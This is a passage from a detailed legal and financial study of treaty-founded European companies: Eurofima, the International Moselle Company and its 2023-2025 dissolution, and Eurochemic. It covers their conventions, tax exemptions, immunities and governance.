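Under Article 1 of the convention, the statutes govern Eurofima, and Swiss law, as the law of the host state, applies "secondarily", where the convention does not depart from it. Under Article 2(a), the statutes and any proper amendment to them "shall be valid and have effect notwithstanding any contrary provision" of Swiss law.

If the Swiss Parliament required that employees elect a third of every company's directors, the rule would not apply to Eurofima, because its statutes give that choice to shareholders. But the 1955 statutes had no rule on whether directors who mismanaged the company were personally liable to its creditors, so Swiss law would have applied to that question.

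The clause also overrides only the host state's law. If Eurofima opened a branch in Paris, for example, Article 2 would not protect its statutes from a conflicting French rule. Instead, Article 6 lets each government with a shareholder railway object to a new branch.

Since an amendment can also override Swiss law, the founders had to decide who could block one. They sorted amendments by subject:

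| Subject of the amendment | Who can block it |
|---|---|
| Seat, purpose, duration, admission of shareholders, special majorities in the general assembly, directors' equal votes, shareholders' guarantees | Any government with a shareholder railway |
| Size of the capital, shareholders' voting rights, composition of the board, distribution of profits | The Swiss government |
| Anything else | No government |

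The Swiss government notifies the other governments of every amendment. An amendment in the first two groups takes effect after three months unless a government with the right to object does so. A government that objects must discuss the amendment with the others if one of them asks, but the convention provides no vote to overrule the objection.

This procedure spares the company a new round of ratifications, which would be a serious obstacle because the first round took so long. The Dutch database lists 47 issues of the national treaty series on Eurofima between 1956 and 2026, and the recent ones record changes to the statutes.

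The third group is the weak point. Read literally, Article 2 would let the shareholders set aside Swiss labour law without any government's consent by writing a rule on, say, staff contracts into the statutes. A court would probably not allow this, because the override clause exists to protect the company's constitution, and the Institute of International Law's 1985 resolution calls for interpreting statutes in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. But the text itself has no such limit, so founders who want one should list the areas of host-state law that the statutes cannot displace.

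### Title to the trains and the state guarantee

Article 3(a) protects Eurofima when it buys equipment and supplies it to a railway under a contract governed by Swiss law. Unless the parties agree otherwise, Eurofima owns the equipment until the railway has paid the whole price, and it does not have to register this ownership. If a railway has paid eight of ten instalments on a train and then falls behind, Eurofima may cancel the contract, take back the train, keep the instalments and claim damages.

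These terms are harsh, but they make a train good security for a loan. According to the preamble, standardised rolling stock suited the scheme because its ownership could pass easily from one country to another. If Eurofima had to take back a standard wagon, it might be able to place it with another railway.

The main protection is the guarantee in Article 5. Where domestic law did not make the state fully liable for its railway's debts, the government had to guarantee what the railway owed to Eurofima. Germany, Austria, Denmark, Italy, Sweden and Switzerland declared when they signed that their states were already liable for their railways' debts.

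Together with the 1955 statutes, this produced several layers of protection against a default:

1. The railway owed the money, and Eurofima could take back equipment it still owned.
2. The railway's state had to pay, either under its own law or under Article 5.
3. Eurofima could use a special guarantee reserve. It built this up from the profit left after it had paid into its ordinary reserve and distributed a dividend of at most 4 per cent.
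4. The shareholders covered the remaining loss in proportion to their shares, each up to the amount of its own shareholding.

A shareholder railway may guarantee the obligations of a railway that owns no shares in Eurofima, but Article 5(b) does not oblige the shareholder's government to guarantee that commitment in turn.

The guarantee in Article 5 covers what the railways owe to Eurofima but not what Eurofima owes to its bondholders, so it leaves open whether member states must pay a treaty company's own debts. Bondholders still benefit indirectly, because the guarantee makes Eurofima's loans safer. Eurofima's pricing reflects this, as when it charged less for risk on part of its Italian loans after a rating agency upgraded Italy. That was the main reason its income from commissions and fees fell from €13.9 million to €12.8 million in 2025, according to EUROFIMA's *Announcement of Financial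 Results 2025* (2026).

### Leaving the convention and settling disputes

A government can leave the convention only when none of its railways holds shares in Eurofima, and it must give three months' notice. After leaving, it is still bound by its Article 5 guarantee for any debts to Eurofima that its railways took on while they were shareholders.

Article 13 sets a further condition for Switzerland. Even if Swiss railways had sold all their shares, the convention would still bind the Swiss government until the company moved its seat to another state. Moving the seat requires an amendment to the statutes, which takes 70 per cent of the votes and no objection from any government that has a shareholder railway. Switzerland would have no such railway by then, so it could not force the move, and any one government that did have one could block it. As the host state, Switzerland would therefore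 find it harder to leave than any other member. Its departure would also do the most harm, because the statutes override Swiss law and Switzerland's tax promises keep the company's costs down.

Under Article 14, disputes between governments about the convention go to the International Court of Justice unless the governments have agreed on another procedure. Eurofima itself cannot bring such a case. If Basel demanded a tax that Switzerland had promised not to levy, the company would have to contest the claim in the Swiss courts or persuade another member government to take up the dispute. The BIS is better placed because its charter lets it bring Switzerland before an international tribunal.

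### Tax neutrality and the six Swiss exemptions

All member governments promised in Article 7 not to make the railways pay more tax because they used Eurofima. Switzerland, as the host country, separately granted the company specific tax exemptions.

#### The neutrality rule

When Eurofima supplies equipment to a railway, Article 7(a) requires governments to ensure that the transaction is taxed no more than if the railway had bought the same equipment directly. Article 7(b) applies the same limit to taxes and customs duties on imports and exports.

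Suppose a country charges a 10 per cent tax each time someone sells a train, and no one can reclaim it. A railway wants a train that costs €100 million before tax. It can buy the train directly from the manufacturer, or Eurofima can buy it and resell it to the railway at the same price. The table shows the total tax in each case, and what happens if the country later doubles the rate.

| Arrangement | Tax at 10% | Tax at 20% |
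|---|---:|---:|
| The railway buys directly | €10 million | €20 million |
| Eurofima buys and resells, with no treaty rule | €20 million | €40 million |
| Eurofima buys and resells under the neutrality rule | €10 million | €20 million |
| Eurofima buys and resells with full exemption | €0 | €0 |

Neutrality removes the second layer of tax but keeps the first, so the treasury collects what it would have collected from a direct purchase. It can also raise the rate later without breaking the treaty. Full exemption would cost the treasury all of that tax and give the railway a tax reason to buy through Eurofima. The two rules have the same result only where the railway would have paid no tax on a direct purchase.

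A rule that costs the treasury nothing is presumably easier for fourteen governments to accept, but it is harder to apply because officials have to work out what the railway would have paid if it had made the purchase itself. Eurofima's transaction has to reflect any discount or special tax rate the railway could have claimed.

The governments also signed a protocol of signature, under which a state need not create a tax exemption if its existing law already produces a neutral result. Germany declared that its law did so. Under Article 10, if a country's legislation later makes the company's work difficult, its government must consult the others when one of them asks. The protocol specifies that this refers particularly to tax legislation.

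Article 7 applies to the supply of equipment. It does not mention tax on Eurofima's own profits, which matters most in the country where the company has its seat.

#### What Switzerland added

Switzerland dealt with the company's own taxes in an Additional Protocol, signed on the same day as the convention. For as long as Eurofima has its seat in Switzerland, the protocol grants it six exemptions:

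1. It pays no stamp duty when it issues shares.
2. It pays no national defence tax on its income, capital and reserves. This was a direct federal tax, and the exemption extends to any direct federal tax that replaces it.
3. Its foreign loans are free of stamp duty on their issue and on interest coupons, and of anticipatory tax, which Switzerland collects at source. Eurofima must place these loans exclusively abroad, keep them off the Swiss stock exchanges and make all payments through foreign agencies.
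4. Switzerland does not collect anticipatory tax on the dividends that Eurofima pays to the railways.
5. It does not pay the additional tax for entry in the commercial register.
6. It pays no cantonal or municipal tax on its income and capital in the canton of Basel-City.

These exemptions go beyond neutrality, because Eurofima owes the federation, the canton and the city none of the profit tax that an ordinary finance company in Basel would owe. Eurofima can add any saving to its reserves or use it to lower the cost of its loans, and the railways benefit either way.

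The list is nonetheless narrow. It has no general clause for new kinds of tax, only a reference to successors of the national defence tax. The third exemption does not cover bonds that Eurofima sells to Swiss investors, and the sixth would not cover the company if it moved to Zurich. The BIS, by contrast, now has a general exemption from direct taxes.

### Whether anyone can sue Eurofima

Nothing in the convention, the 1955 statutes, the protocol of signature or the Additional Protocol grants Eurofima immunity from suit or protects its property from seizure. These documents would therefore not stop a creditor who won a judgment against the company from enforcing it.

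Under Article 3(b), if Eurofima and a railway have made their contract under Swiss law and one of them brings a dispute to the Swiss courts, those courts must hear it. The French text in the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Convention relative à la constitution d'«Eurofima»* likewise provides that the courts *connaîtront* (shall hear) such cases. Six signatories, including France and Italy, declared that the French version would prevail if the language versions differed.

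There is only a weak argument that Article 3(b), by covering only contracts with railways, implies immunity from claims by everyone else, such as bondholders, suppliers and tenants. Article 3(b) could be an exception only if there were a general rule of immunity, and the documents contain none. Seidl-Hohenveldern's 1980 draft for the Institute of International Law also denied that jointly owned enterprises had immunity under customary international law.

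Swiss practice with other bodies supports this reading. According to a paper published by the Council of Europe, Switzerland's headquarters agreements usually grant immunity from suit expressly, as the one with the World Trade Organization does. Switzerland also insists that the organisation give people who cannot sue it another way to settle private disputes. Eurofima's convention has no such arrangement for its bondholders or suppliers. This comparison is only supporting evidence, because the World Trade Organization was founded forty years after the convention.

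According to a secondhand report, a Swiss court nevertheless granted Eurofima immunity. Such a ruling would need a basis outside the 1955 documents, perhaps a separate agreement with Switzerland like the one the BIS obtained in 1987, or a broader view of customary law than Seidl-Hohenveldern's. The ruling would also be hard to extend to the railway contracts covered by Article 3(b). Unless the judgment itself confirms the report, the treaty texts are the better guide, and under them anyone with a claim can sue Eurofima like any other Swiss company.

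### Eurofima today

Eurofima had a balance sheet of €15.4 billion at the end of 2025. It made a profit of €34.7 million that year, up from €32.8 million in 2024. The 2025 profit was only about 0.2 per cent of the balance sheet, which fits a company that exists to provide cheap finance to its owners. Eurofima reported that all its assets were performing and that 2025 was its 69th consecutive year without a loss from a railway's failure to pay. Standard & Poor's and Fitch rated it AA and Moody's rated it Aa2, all with a stable outlook.

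Eurofima's impressive record leaves part of its system of guarantees untested. If no railway has ever caused it a loss, its shareholders have never had to cover one.

#### The amendments of 2025

On 16 October 2025 the shareholders approved changes to twelve articles of the statutes, the most extensive recent revision. The Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad, published the French text in *Verdrag nopens de oprichting van de „Eurofima”* (2026).

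The company now has no fixed end date. The founders had given it fifty years from 1956, and the owners had evidently extended this, probably to 20 November 2056, since the new statutes still use that date in a pricing formula. Under Article 12, the convention lasts as long as the company does, so the convention and the Article 5 guarantee now have no fixed end date either. This avoids the doubt that arose over the coal company Saarlor when its treaty provisions expired.

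Eurofima can also finance more kinds of vehicle, including metros and trams. Its shareholders may be states, regions, public agencies or companies that run rail services in the public interest, including companies formed under private law. A new shareholder normally needs its state's guarantee, unless it is a member state. Regional bodies that join only to guarantee loans to railways outside the company can also be exempt if they have backing from their region, pay for their shares in full and are not likely to harm Eurofima's credit rating.

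The revised capital had two classes of shares. Class A amounted to 2.6 billion Swiss francs, of which the shareholders had paid in 20 per cent, or 520 million. The board could call for the remaining 2.08 billion, which gave lenders a further reserve to cover the company's debts. Class B amounted to 50 million francs, fully paid, and its holders do not have to guarantee the company's financing contracts. Once the class A shareholders have no guarantee obligations left, the company will merge the two classes.

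After the merger, shareholders will be able to sell shares back to the company once a year. The price is the share's part of the company's adjusted net assets, discounted at 4 per cent a year for the time left until 20 November 2056. With exactly *t* years left, this gives:

price = net asset value per share ÷ 1.04^*t*

If a share had a net asset value of 1,000 francs and the company set the price twenty years before 20 November 2056, the seller would receive about 456 francs. From that date the seller would receive the full 1,000. The discount discourages owners from taking capital out early. If the shares offered exceed 60 per cent of the total at the time of the merger, a special meeting must first decide whether to dissolve the company instead. A formula like this would have prevented much of the dispute over the BIS's buy-out price.

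#### How the amendments took effect

Any government with a shareholder railway could object to several of the amended articles, including those on the company's purpose and duration. Switzerland notified the member states on 10 November 2025 and gave them until 20 February 2026 to object. None did, and the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Modifications des statuts* (2026) declared the amendments applicable from 21 February. Twenty-five states thus tacitly accepted a permanent company and, with it, a permanent treaty.

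EUROFIMA's *Approved Amendments to Statutes* (2026) gives a later effective date, 5 March, when the Basel commercial register notified the company that the changes had been entered. The two dates reflect the two legal systems that apply to the company. Under the convention, such amendments take effect once the objection period has passed, and the register is not mentioned. Since the convention ranks above Swiss law, 21 February seems the better date for relations between the owners, although an outsider who consulted the register between the two dates might have a fair claim to rely on the old text. The twelve-day gap appears to have had no consequences, but a founding treaty could easily avoid the uncertainty by specifying which date applies.

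The shareholders have continued to amend the statutes. In June 2024 they removed the list of all shareholders, according to a 2024 issue of the Tractatenblad. The company now keeps a register of shareholders and publishes it on its website, so a transfer of shares no longer requires amending the list in the statutes. On 9 June 2026 the shareholders decided to convert the share capital from Swiss francs to euros, according to a later issue of the Tractatenblad.

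## The Moselle canal company: a German limited company owned by three states

The International Moselle Company was a *Gesellschaft mit beschränkter Haftung* (GmbH), the form of limited company that small and medium-sized German firms commonly use. France, West Germany and Luxembourg founded it by treaty to pay for making the Moselle navigable. It was much closer to an ordinary company than Eurofima or the BIS. It had wide tax exemptions but no immunities, and German company law applied to it with only a few changes. It never earned enough to repay what the states lent it, and in 2023 they agreed to dissolve it.

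### Why the states built the waterway and what they left to the company

France and West Germany signed several agreements on 27 October 1956. In one, France accepted that the Saar would come under the West German constitution from 1 January 1957 (CVCE, *Traité sur le règlement de la question sarroise*, 1956). Another dealt with the Upper Rhine, and a third, which Luxembourg also signed, dealt with the Moselle. The West German parliament's foreign affairs committee reported on all three treaties together (Deutscher Bundestag, *Schriftlicher Bericht des Ausschusses für auswärtige Angelegenheiten*).

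France had the most to gain from the Moselle, which would connect the steelworks of Lorraine to the Rhine, and the division of costs fits this. According to the United Nations' *Convention on the Canalization of the Moselle* (1956), France promised two-thirds of the money and Germany about a third, although only 55 of the 540 kilometres of riverbank were French and 448 were German. The German government apparently worried about the Saar's industry. In a letter signed the same day as the convention, France agreed to support German requests to the European Coal and Steel Community for measures to help the Saar once the river opened, as long as they cost France and French firms nothing.

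The plan was to open 270 kilometres of river, from Thionville in France to Koblenz on the Rhine, to vessels of 1,500 tonnes, which required 13 dams and 14 locks. On each country's stretch, the national waterway service, not the company, drew up the plans, bought the land, awarded the contracts and supervised the work. The company raised the money, set the yearly programme based on the services' proposals, approved contracts and paid the bills. Land purchases, major changes and the design of each structure also needed its agreement.

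The company paid for the land, but under Article 3 each state's services bought it for the benefit of their own state. Each state then ran and maintained its own section under Article 6, and Article 7 reserved hydroelectric power to the states. The company therefore took on the debts for the waterway but had no locks, dams or power stations to sell.

The company also had no public powers, and a private finance company could have done its job. Only the states could expropriate land, and the convention gave the regulation of shipping to a separate intergovernmental body in Trier, the Moselle Commission.

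### How the convention uses German company law

Article 9 of the United Nations text ranks the rules that govern the company: the convention first, then the statutes, then the German law on GmbHs. German law therefore applies only to matters the first two don't cover, as Swiss law does for Eurofima. But it matters more in practice here, because the founders wrote only 28 short articles of statutes and otherwise relied on an existing type of company. The Institute of International Law's 1985 resolution also recognises this option.

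The company's legal personality came from German law too. Under Article 10, it came into existence when it was entered in the German commercial register, and the partners could apply for registration as soon as each had paid in a twentieth of its contribution. The convention entered into force on 31 December 1956 and gave them a month to form the company. The Moselle Commission dates the company's foundation to 1957.

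#### Protection against changes in German law

If Germany later changed its company law in a way that harmed the partners' rights, Article 9(2) obliged the German government to take all necessary steps to safeguard those rights. This obligation is weaker than Eurofima's override clause, which a court can apply directly. If Germany had given employees a third of the seats on every company's supervisory council, for example, the new law would have conflicted with the Moselle statutes, which reserve all the seats for the partners' appointees. The partners could have argued that Article 9(1) already put their statutes above the new law, but the founders evidently did not want to rely on that alone. France could also have demanded that Germany exempt the company, and gone to arbitration if Germany refused. Article 9(2) covers only the partners' rights, so it would not have helped a creditor or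 an employee.

The statutes exclude several German rules by name. Article 26 rules out dissolution by a court or an administrative authority, which German GmbH law allows. Article 27 forbids any partner to leave or to expel another, "even for serious reasons" (translated). A contract between private founders could not remove the authorities' power to close a company, so the states did need a treaty for that exclusion.

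#### Keeping France and Germany equal

The German and French partners each contributed DM 50 million of the DM 102 million share capital, and Luxembourg contributed DM 2 million. Regional and local authorities could also become partners. Under Article 12 the company had one German and one French manager, who had to agree on every decision, and neither could bind the company alone. If they disagreed, either could take the matter to the supervisory council.

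Germany and France each appointed six members of this council and Luxembourg two. The chair alternated every year between a German and a French member. The other country provided the first vice-chair, and Luxembourg provided the second. Decisions needed two-thirds of the members present or represented. With all 14 there, that meant ten votes, so neither Germany nor France could outvote the other with only Luxembourg's support. The same was true in the general assembly, where most decisions needed two-thirds of the capital. Luxembourg could veto decisions that directly affected its territory. It could also veto share transfers and changes to the statutes, because these had to be unanimous.

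These rules gave neither large partner control, but they provided no way to resolve a disagreement between the two. The statutes have no casting vote, so a deadlock in the council would have gone back to the governments.

Article 14 required the states to consult, by the time the river opened, on how the company should change once the works were complete. The waterway opened in 1964, and the company continued for another six decades, distributing tolls and keeping the old loans on its books.

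### Tax exemptions without immunities

Under Article 46 of the United Nations text, the states may not tax the undertaking more heavily than if their own administrations had done the work. Eurofima's tax rule is also based on neutrality, but it compares Eurofima's transactions with a purchase by a railway, which might owe tax. A government department building a lock owes very little, so the Moselle rule gives an almost complete exemption.

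The article then lists what this means in particular. As long as the company keeps to its purpose, it is exempt from:

- taxes on its formation, capital increases and dissolution, and on the states' loans to it;
- taxes on buying the property it needs, except that Germany may charge its land transfer tax;
- taxes on profits and special taxes on industrial and commercial businesses;
- taxes on the income from its property and on occupying it, unless they pay for a service;
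- turnover tax on its dealings with the three administrations;
- wealth taxes;
- taxes on issuing and trading its shares and bonds, where the company or the states would have to pay them.

Housing for staff does not qualify for the property and wealth tax exemptions. The list of exemptions is introduced by the French word *notamment* (in particular), so it may cover taxes it does not mention. It is therefore more flexible than the six exemptions Switzerland gave Eurofima, and it binds all three states, whereas Eurofima's exemptions bind only Switzerland. Article 47 adds temporary relief from customs duties on construction machinery. Staff get no exemption from income tax. They may choose the social security system of their home country, that of their place of work, or a scheme proposed by the company. In letters exchanged when the convention was signed, Germany promised to let staff and their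 families settle there without immigration restrictions and bring in their furniture and personal effects duty-free.

Neither the convention nor the statutes grant the company immunity from suit or seizure. A creditor could sue it in the German courts like any other GmbH and enforce the judgment against its assets. Most builders probably had no reason to sue it, because the waterway services awarded the contracts and handled the litigation. The company took part only when a case raised a fundamental question or involved a lot of money.

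The convention's dispute procedure, in Articles 57 to 61, covers only disputes between the states. If they cannot settle one within three months, any of them can take it to an arbitral tribunal. Each side appoints one arbitrator, and the two arbitrators choose an umpire from a third state. If any appointment is still missing after another three months, a party can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to make it. During construction, the states could also agree to put an urgent dispute to a single expert. The company cannot use either procedure, so it could not have brought a tax claim against Germany, for example, as the BIS can against Switzerland.

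### Where the money came from

The founders estimated the cost at DM 370 million at August 1955 prices. They split it as follows, in millions of marks:

| | Germany | France | Luxembourg | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Share capital | 50 | 50 | 2 | 102 |
| Grants | 70 | 10 | 0 | 80 |
| Loans | 0 | 188 | 0 | 188 |
| Total | 120 | 248 | 2 | 370 |

The grants were for benefits other than navigation, and the company never had to repay them. It called up the share capital first, then drew on 198 million in French grants and loans and 70 million in German grants, in proportion to those totals. If the works cost more than 370 million, Germany and France would pay the excess in the ratio of 120 to 250, and Luxembourg would pay nothing.

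The states also promised in Article 15 to provide the money the company needed for its task. A state could meet its share by guaranteeing a loan that the company raised elsewhere. That state then had to supply the money for interest and repayment, and the loan could not increase the other partners' obligations.

### How the tolls were supposed to repay it

Shipping on the Moselle paid a toll. The states collected it and passed it to the company, which had to distribute the year's receipts by 1 March of the following year. Articles 19 and 20 of the United Nations text set the order of payment:

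1. the cost of collecting the tolls;
2. the company's running costs;
3. the wages of lock staff and some dam staff;
4. a flat sum for maintenance and renewal, DM 1.9 million a year at 1955 prices, which the states shared by length of riverbank;
5. interest on the loans at 5 per cent;
6. repayment of the loans, up to a constant annual payment of 5.5 per cent of their original total, including the interest;
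7. a return of 3 per cent on the share capital;
8. early repayment of the loans;
9. repayment of the share capital.

If a year's tolls did not cover the first four items, the company made up the shortfall from later tolls before it paid anything else. It could also set aside up to one year's running costs as a reserve.

On the original plan, with loans of DM 188 million, interest was DM 9.4 million in the first year. The constant payment was 10.34 million, so 0.94 million went towards repaying the loans. The return on capital was 3.06 million. The company therefore needed to have DM 13.4 million a year left after the first four items to pay everyone on schedule. The table shows what would have happened in the first year at different levels of income, in millions of marks.

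| Left after the first four items | Interest | Scheduled repayment | Return on capital | Early repayment |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 6.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 9.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 9.40 | 0.94 | 3.06 | 1.60 |

Even on schedule, repayment was slow. After *n* years of full payments, the share of the loans still outstanding would be:

1.1 − 0.1 × 1.05^*n*

This reaches zero when 1.05^*n* = 11, after about 49 years. Payments were due to start on 1 January of the year after the first commercial voyage. The canal opened in 1964, so the loans would have run until about 2014.

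When the tolls were too low, Article 20(2) deferred the interest, the annual payments and the return on capital until the company had enough money. The states had in effect agreed that their loans would be repaid only from the tolls.

#### Why it did not work

The German government gives its account in its bill to ratify the treaty that ended the company, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Vierten Protokoll vom 18. September 2023* (Bundesregierung, 2025). The 1956 forecast relied on coal and steel traffic, but heavy industry in Lorraine began to decline just as the waterway opened, and industry in the Saar followed later. The company could not make up for this by raising its tolls, because Article 22 tied them to those on two German rivers, the Main and the Neckar. The three governments could have agreed on different rates under Article 24(3), though higher tolls might have driven more cargo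 away.

By 2025 the company owed Germany about €81 million in loans and France about €263 million, before interest. The original plan had no German loan, so the German money must have paid for costs above the estimate. At the official conversion rate, the German loan was worth DM 158 million. Under the 120 to 250 rule, France would have lent about DM 330 million on top of its original DM 188 million. France's total would then be about €265 million, almost exactly the figure in the bill. If loans covered all the extra spending, that spending was about DM 485 million, more than the whole original estimate.

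The German and Luxembourg governments disagree about when the company's earnings first fell short of its scheduled loan repayments. The German government says the company never earned enough to make them. Luxembourg's foreign minister says in *Projet de loi 8347* (Bettel 2024) that the shortfall began only in the 1990s. The loan balances support the German account because they are so close to what the states would have lent originally.

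Bettel's bill also attributes the size of the debt to compound interest, but the German figures are more consistent with simple interest. Over sixty years, interest at 5 per cent on €81 million would come to €243 million if simple and about €1.4 billion if compounded. Germany put its unpaid interest at about €212 million. Simple interest was also the better reading of the treaty, because Article 20 does not provide for interest on deferred interest.

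Luxembourg received about €1 million a year for lock staff from 2013 to 2021, according to Bettel. But its share of the flat sum for maintenance fell from €315,912 in 2013 to nothing in 2018, 2020 and 2021. In those years the tolls ran out at the fourth item on the list, well short of the payments to lenders.

Over-indebtedness can force an ordinary GmbH into insolvency, and the Moselle company's statutes do not rule this out. The company presumably survived because it owed nearly all its debt to its owners, who had agreed to wait for tolls that never came.

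### Whether owner states can ignore their own treaty

Lawyers call the states that conclude a treaty the "masters of the treaty" because they can change it. Seidl-Hohenveldern extended this idea to companies that states own jointly. The statutes of these companies usually include an amendment procedure, but he argued that the partner states may disregard it as long as they act together. He thought this applied even to a company governed by national law, unless the procedure was part of that country's mandatory law.

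Article 12 of the convention provides for two managers. If the three Moselle states had simply agreed to appoint a third, from Luxembourg, none of them could have complained afterwards. Seidl-Hohenveldern cited a similar rule in private law. In 1966 Germany's Federal Court held that the partners to a contract could change it by all departing from its terms over a period of time, even though the contract required changes in writing.

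The coal company Saarlor is a harder case. Its 25-year term ended in 1981, and its owners carried on without a new treaty. This was lawful if the masters of the treaty can do whatever they agree on, but Seidl-Hohenveldern himself doubted that it was, because the treaty was so specific about the term. He also warned that national constitutions may be stricter than international law about how a treaty changes domestic law.

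His doubt is justified, because a time limit does more than a rule on amendments. An amendment procedure mainly protects the partners from one another, so they can waive it together. But Saarlor also depended on the treaty's exceptions to French and German company law. The two governments could promise each other to keep the company going, but it is difficult to see how that promise alone could extend those exceptions beyond the treaty's term. If a supplier had sued Saarlor in 1985 and argued that ordinary company law now applied, the owners' unanimity would not have defeated that argument, because the supplier had never agreed to the extension.

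The doctrine is therefore sound between the owners but much weaker against everyone else. Rolshoven and Jehne's view that Saarlor's statutes allowed the extension avoids some of this difficulty, because the extension would then rest on a power the founders had granted from the start.

### The end of the Moselle company

The Moselle states formally amended their treaty with a protocol, signed on 18 September 2023, that deleted the chapters on the works, the company and its finances. Abolishing the common tolls also required an amendment. Those tolls were supposed to follow the rates on the Main and Neckar, which ended in 2019 when Germany stopped charging tolls on its other inland waterways.

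France still wanted users to pay for its waterways and asked for compensation. Under the annex to the protocol, Germany and Luxembourg agreed to give the French waterways agency their share of the tolls from January 2023 to June 2025, minus certain costs. The German government expected to pay about €9.5 million, and Luxembourg between €2.5 million and €3 million. All three states gave up their claims on the company. Germany's came to about €317 million in loans, interest and capital, although it had long since stopped counting on the money in its budget. The company's assets of any value amounted to a few thousand euros.

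The annex called for the owners to dissolve the company by a shareholders' resolution between 1 July and 31 December 2025. Any state that failed to take a necessary step had to compensate the others. This was sensible because either large partner could have blocked the resolution.

Ratification took more than two years. Luxembourg's parliament approved the protocol in October 2024. The German parliament passed its ratification law on 26 June 2025, and the upper house let it through on 11 July, according to the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zu dem Vierten Protokoll vom 18. September 2023* (2025). The three states exchanged their ratifications in Berlin on 19 November 2025, and the tolls ended at once, according to *Nord-Ostsee-Kanal* (2026) in the shipping magazine Schifffahrt und Technik.

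That left the company with no business except its own liquidation, which follows German company law. The German government expected the liquidation to take about 15 months, including a compulsory waiting period of a year. If the owners passed their resolution by the deadline, the company should disappear from the commercial register in early 2027. The Moselle Commission continues to regulate shipping on the river.

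## Eurochemic: a nuclear company with treaty privileges in Belgium

Eurochemic, the European Company for the Chemical Processing of Irradiated Fuels, was a joint-stock company in Mol, Belgium. Twelve governments founded it by treaty in 1957 to recover uranium and plutonium from spent reactor fuel. The treaty barred creditors from seizing its plant and exempted the company from Belgian direct taxes, but did not protect it from lawsuits. The treaty also gave a committee of government representatives a veto over the company's most important decisions. When the business failed, the governments kept it open and eventually paid more than they had agreed to invest.

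The plant ran from 1966 to 1974 and processed about 220 tonnes of fuel, according to Eurochemic's *Activity Report 1981* (1982). Its founders had hoped it would become the core of a European industry, but it never did because it was small and had to compete with national projects, as the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *History of the Eurochemic Company, 1956-1990* (1996) explains.

### A company founded directly by treaty

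The governments signed the convention in Paris on 20 December 1957, and the shareholders signed the statutes the same day. Both texts appear in the Austrian Nationalrat's *Übereinkommen über die Gründung der Europäischen Gesellschaft für die chemische Aufarbeitung* (1959), the bill put to Austria's parliament to approve the convention. Under Article 1, the company would exist once the shareholders had signed the statutes and the convention was in force. Article 2 gave it legal personality. It did not need a charter from the host state, as the BIS did, or an entry in a commercial register, as the Moselle company did.

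The convention could enter into force only when Belgium had ratified it and the ratifying countries accounted for 80 per cent of the capital. It entered into force on 27 July 1959. The American Society of International Law's *Convention on the Constitution of the European Company for the Chemical Processing* (1959) lists ten ratifications, with none from Italy or Sweden. Those ten countries accounted for 324 of the 400 shares, or 81 per cent, and would have fallen short of the threshold without Portugal's six shares.

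Article 2 ranks the convention first, then the statutes, and applies Belgian law to whatever they leave open. The Austrian government's notes on the bill describe the statutes as a private-law contract, although they form part of the convention. According to the notes, a treaty was needed because the plant was politically sensitive enough to require international inspection and because the company was to have special privileges. The governments seem to have been wary of those privileges, since the preamble to the convention says that they set no precedent for later joint undertakings.

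### Protection from seizure but not from lawsuits

Under Article 6, the company's installations and archives were inviolable, and no authority could requisition, expropriate or confiscate its property by administrative order. The protection extended to material in transit, so Belgium could not have commandeered a load of Danish fuel on its way to Mol during an energy shortage. But inspectors could enter the plant to enforce court decisions and rules on public health and accident prevention.

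The convention grants no immunity from suit. The English version of Article 2 mentions only the power to "institute legal proceedings", but the French and German versions refer more broadly to being a party in court. Article 6 also implies that creditors can win judgments, because it allows them to seize the company's property with a court order, except for the installations and materials the company needs for its work.

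This exception was large because the plant was expected to cost $12 million of the company's $20 million capital, according to the Austrian notes. An unpaid builder who won a judgment could have attached the company's bank account but not the plant. After 1974, the builder might have argued that the idle plant was no longer necessary for the company's activity, but a contaminated reprocessing plant would have been hard to sell.

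The convention has no clause on liability for nuclear accidents, and Western European states did not agree on a common liability treaty until 1960. Until such a treaty applied, Belgian law determined when the company had to pay. A farmer whose land the plant had contaminated could have sued, but would have faced the same obstacle as the builder in enforcing a judgment. The founders required neither insurance nor a state guarantee for such claims. Accidents remained possible after the plant closed. According to Eurochemic, a chemical reaction in December 1981 set fire to four drums of waste mixed with bitumen, with limited consequences.

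### Tax and customs privileges that could expire

Article 7 exempted the company from all direct taxes in Belgium on its property, assets and income. This was broader than Eurofima's six exemptions and close to what the BIS obtained thirty years later. The company was also exempt from:

- charges on its formation, share issues and dissolution;
- transfer and registration charges on the land it bought, in Belgium or any other country where it had installations;
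- exceptional or discriminatory Belgian taxes, such as a special levy on its capital.

It still had to pay for public utilities. The article does not mention general turnover taxes, or tax on the dividends that shareholders received.

Under Article 8, the company could import equipment and raw materials free of customs duties and import restrictions, but could resell them in the country of import only on terms agreed with that country's government. Nuclear material could move between the company and the participating countries without duties or restrictions. Employees could bring in their furniture and a car duty-free, but were not exempt from income tax.

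Some of these privileges were temporary. Under Article 17, the tax exemptions and the customs exemption for equipment would continue "beyond the first period of five years" only if all the governments agreed. The convention was to run for fifteen years and then renew itself for five years at a time. The Austrian notes take this period to be the first renewal, and the German text supports that reading, though the phrase could also mean five years from the founding. On the Austrian reading, the exemptions were secure until July 1979. Belgium could then have ended them by refusing its consent and taxed the company, which by that time had no business and was treating its waste. The exemptions that could lapse included the one from charges on dissolution, which the company would soon need.

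### Safeguards and disputes between governments

A reprocessing plant separates plutonium, which can be used in weapons. Article 5 therefore placed the company and its products under an international inspection system, which OEEC countries had set up in a separate treaty on the same day. Governments joining Eurochemic later had to join that system too. Because Mol was also in the territory of the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), inspections there had to follow a special agreement provided for in the inspection treaty.

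The inspection system had its own tribunal, whose protocol appears with the treaty in the UK Foreign Office's *Convention on the Establishment of a Security Control* (1960). Eurochemic's founders used this tribunal for disputes between governments about the company's convention, but it could hear a case only if the governments concerned agreed. If Belgium had taxed the company in breach of Article 7, Belgium could have blocked the case by refusing to agree. The company had no access to the tribunal and would have had to contest the tax under Belgian law. By contrast, Eurofima's members can go to the International Court of Justice, and the Moselle states could demand arbitration.

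### Who owned the company

The founders chose a joint-stock company partly so that governments, public bodies and private firms could all take part, according to the Austrian notes. They divided the 400 shares, worth $50,000 each, as follows:

| Type of owner | Owners and their shares | Total |
|---|---|---:|
| Governments | Germany 68, Belgium 44, Netherlands 30, Switzerland 30, Denmark 22, Austria 20, Norway 20, Turkey 16 | 250 |
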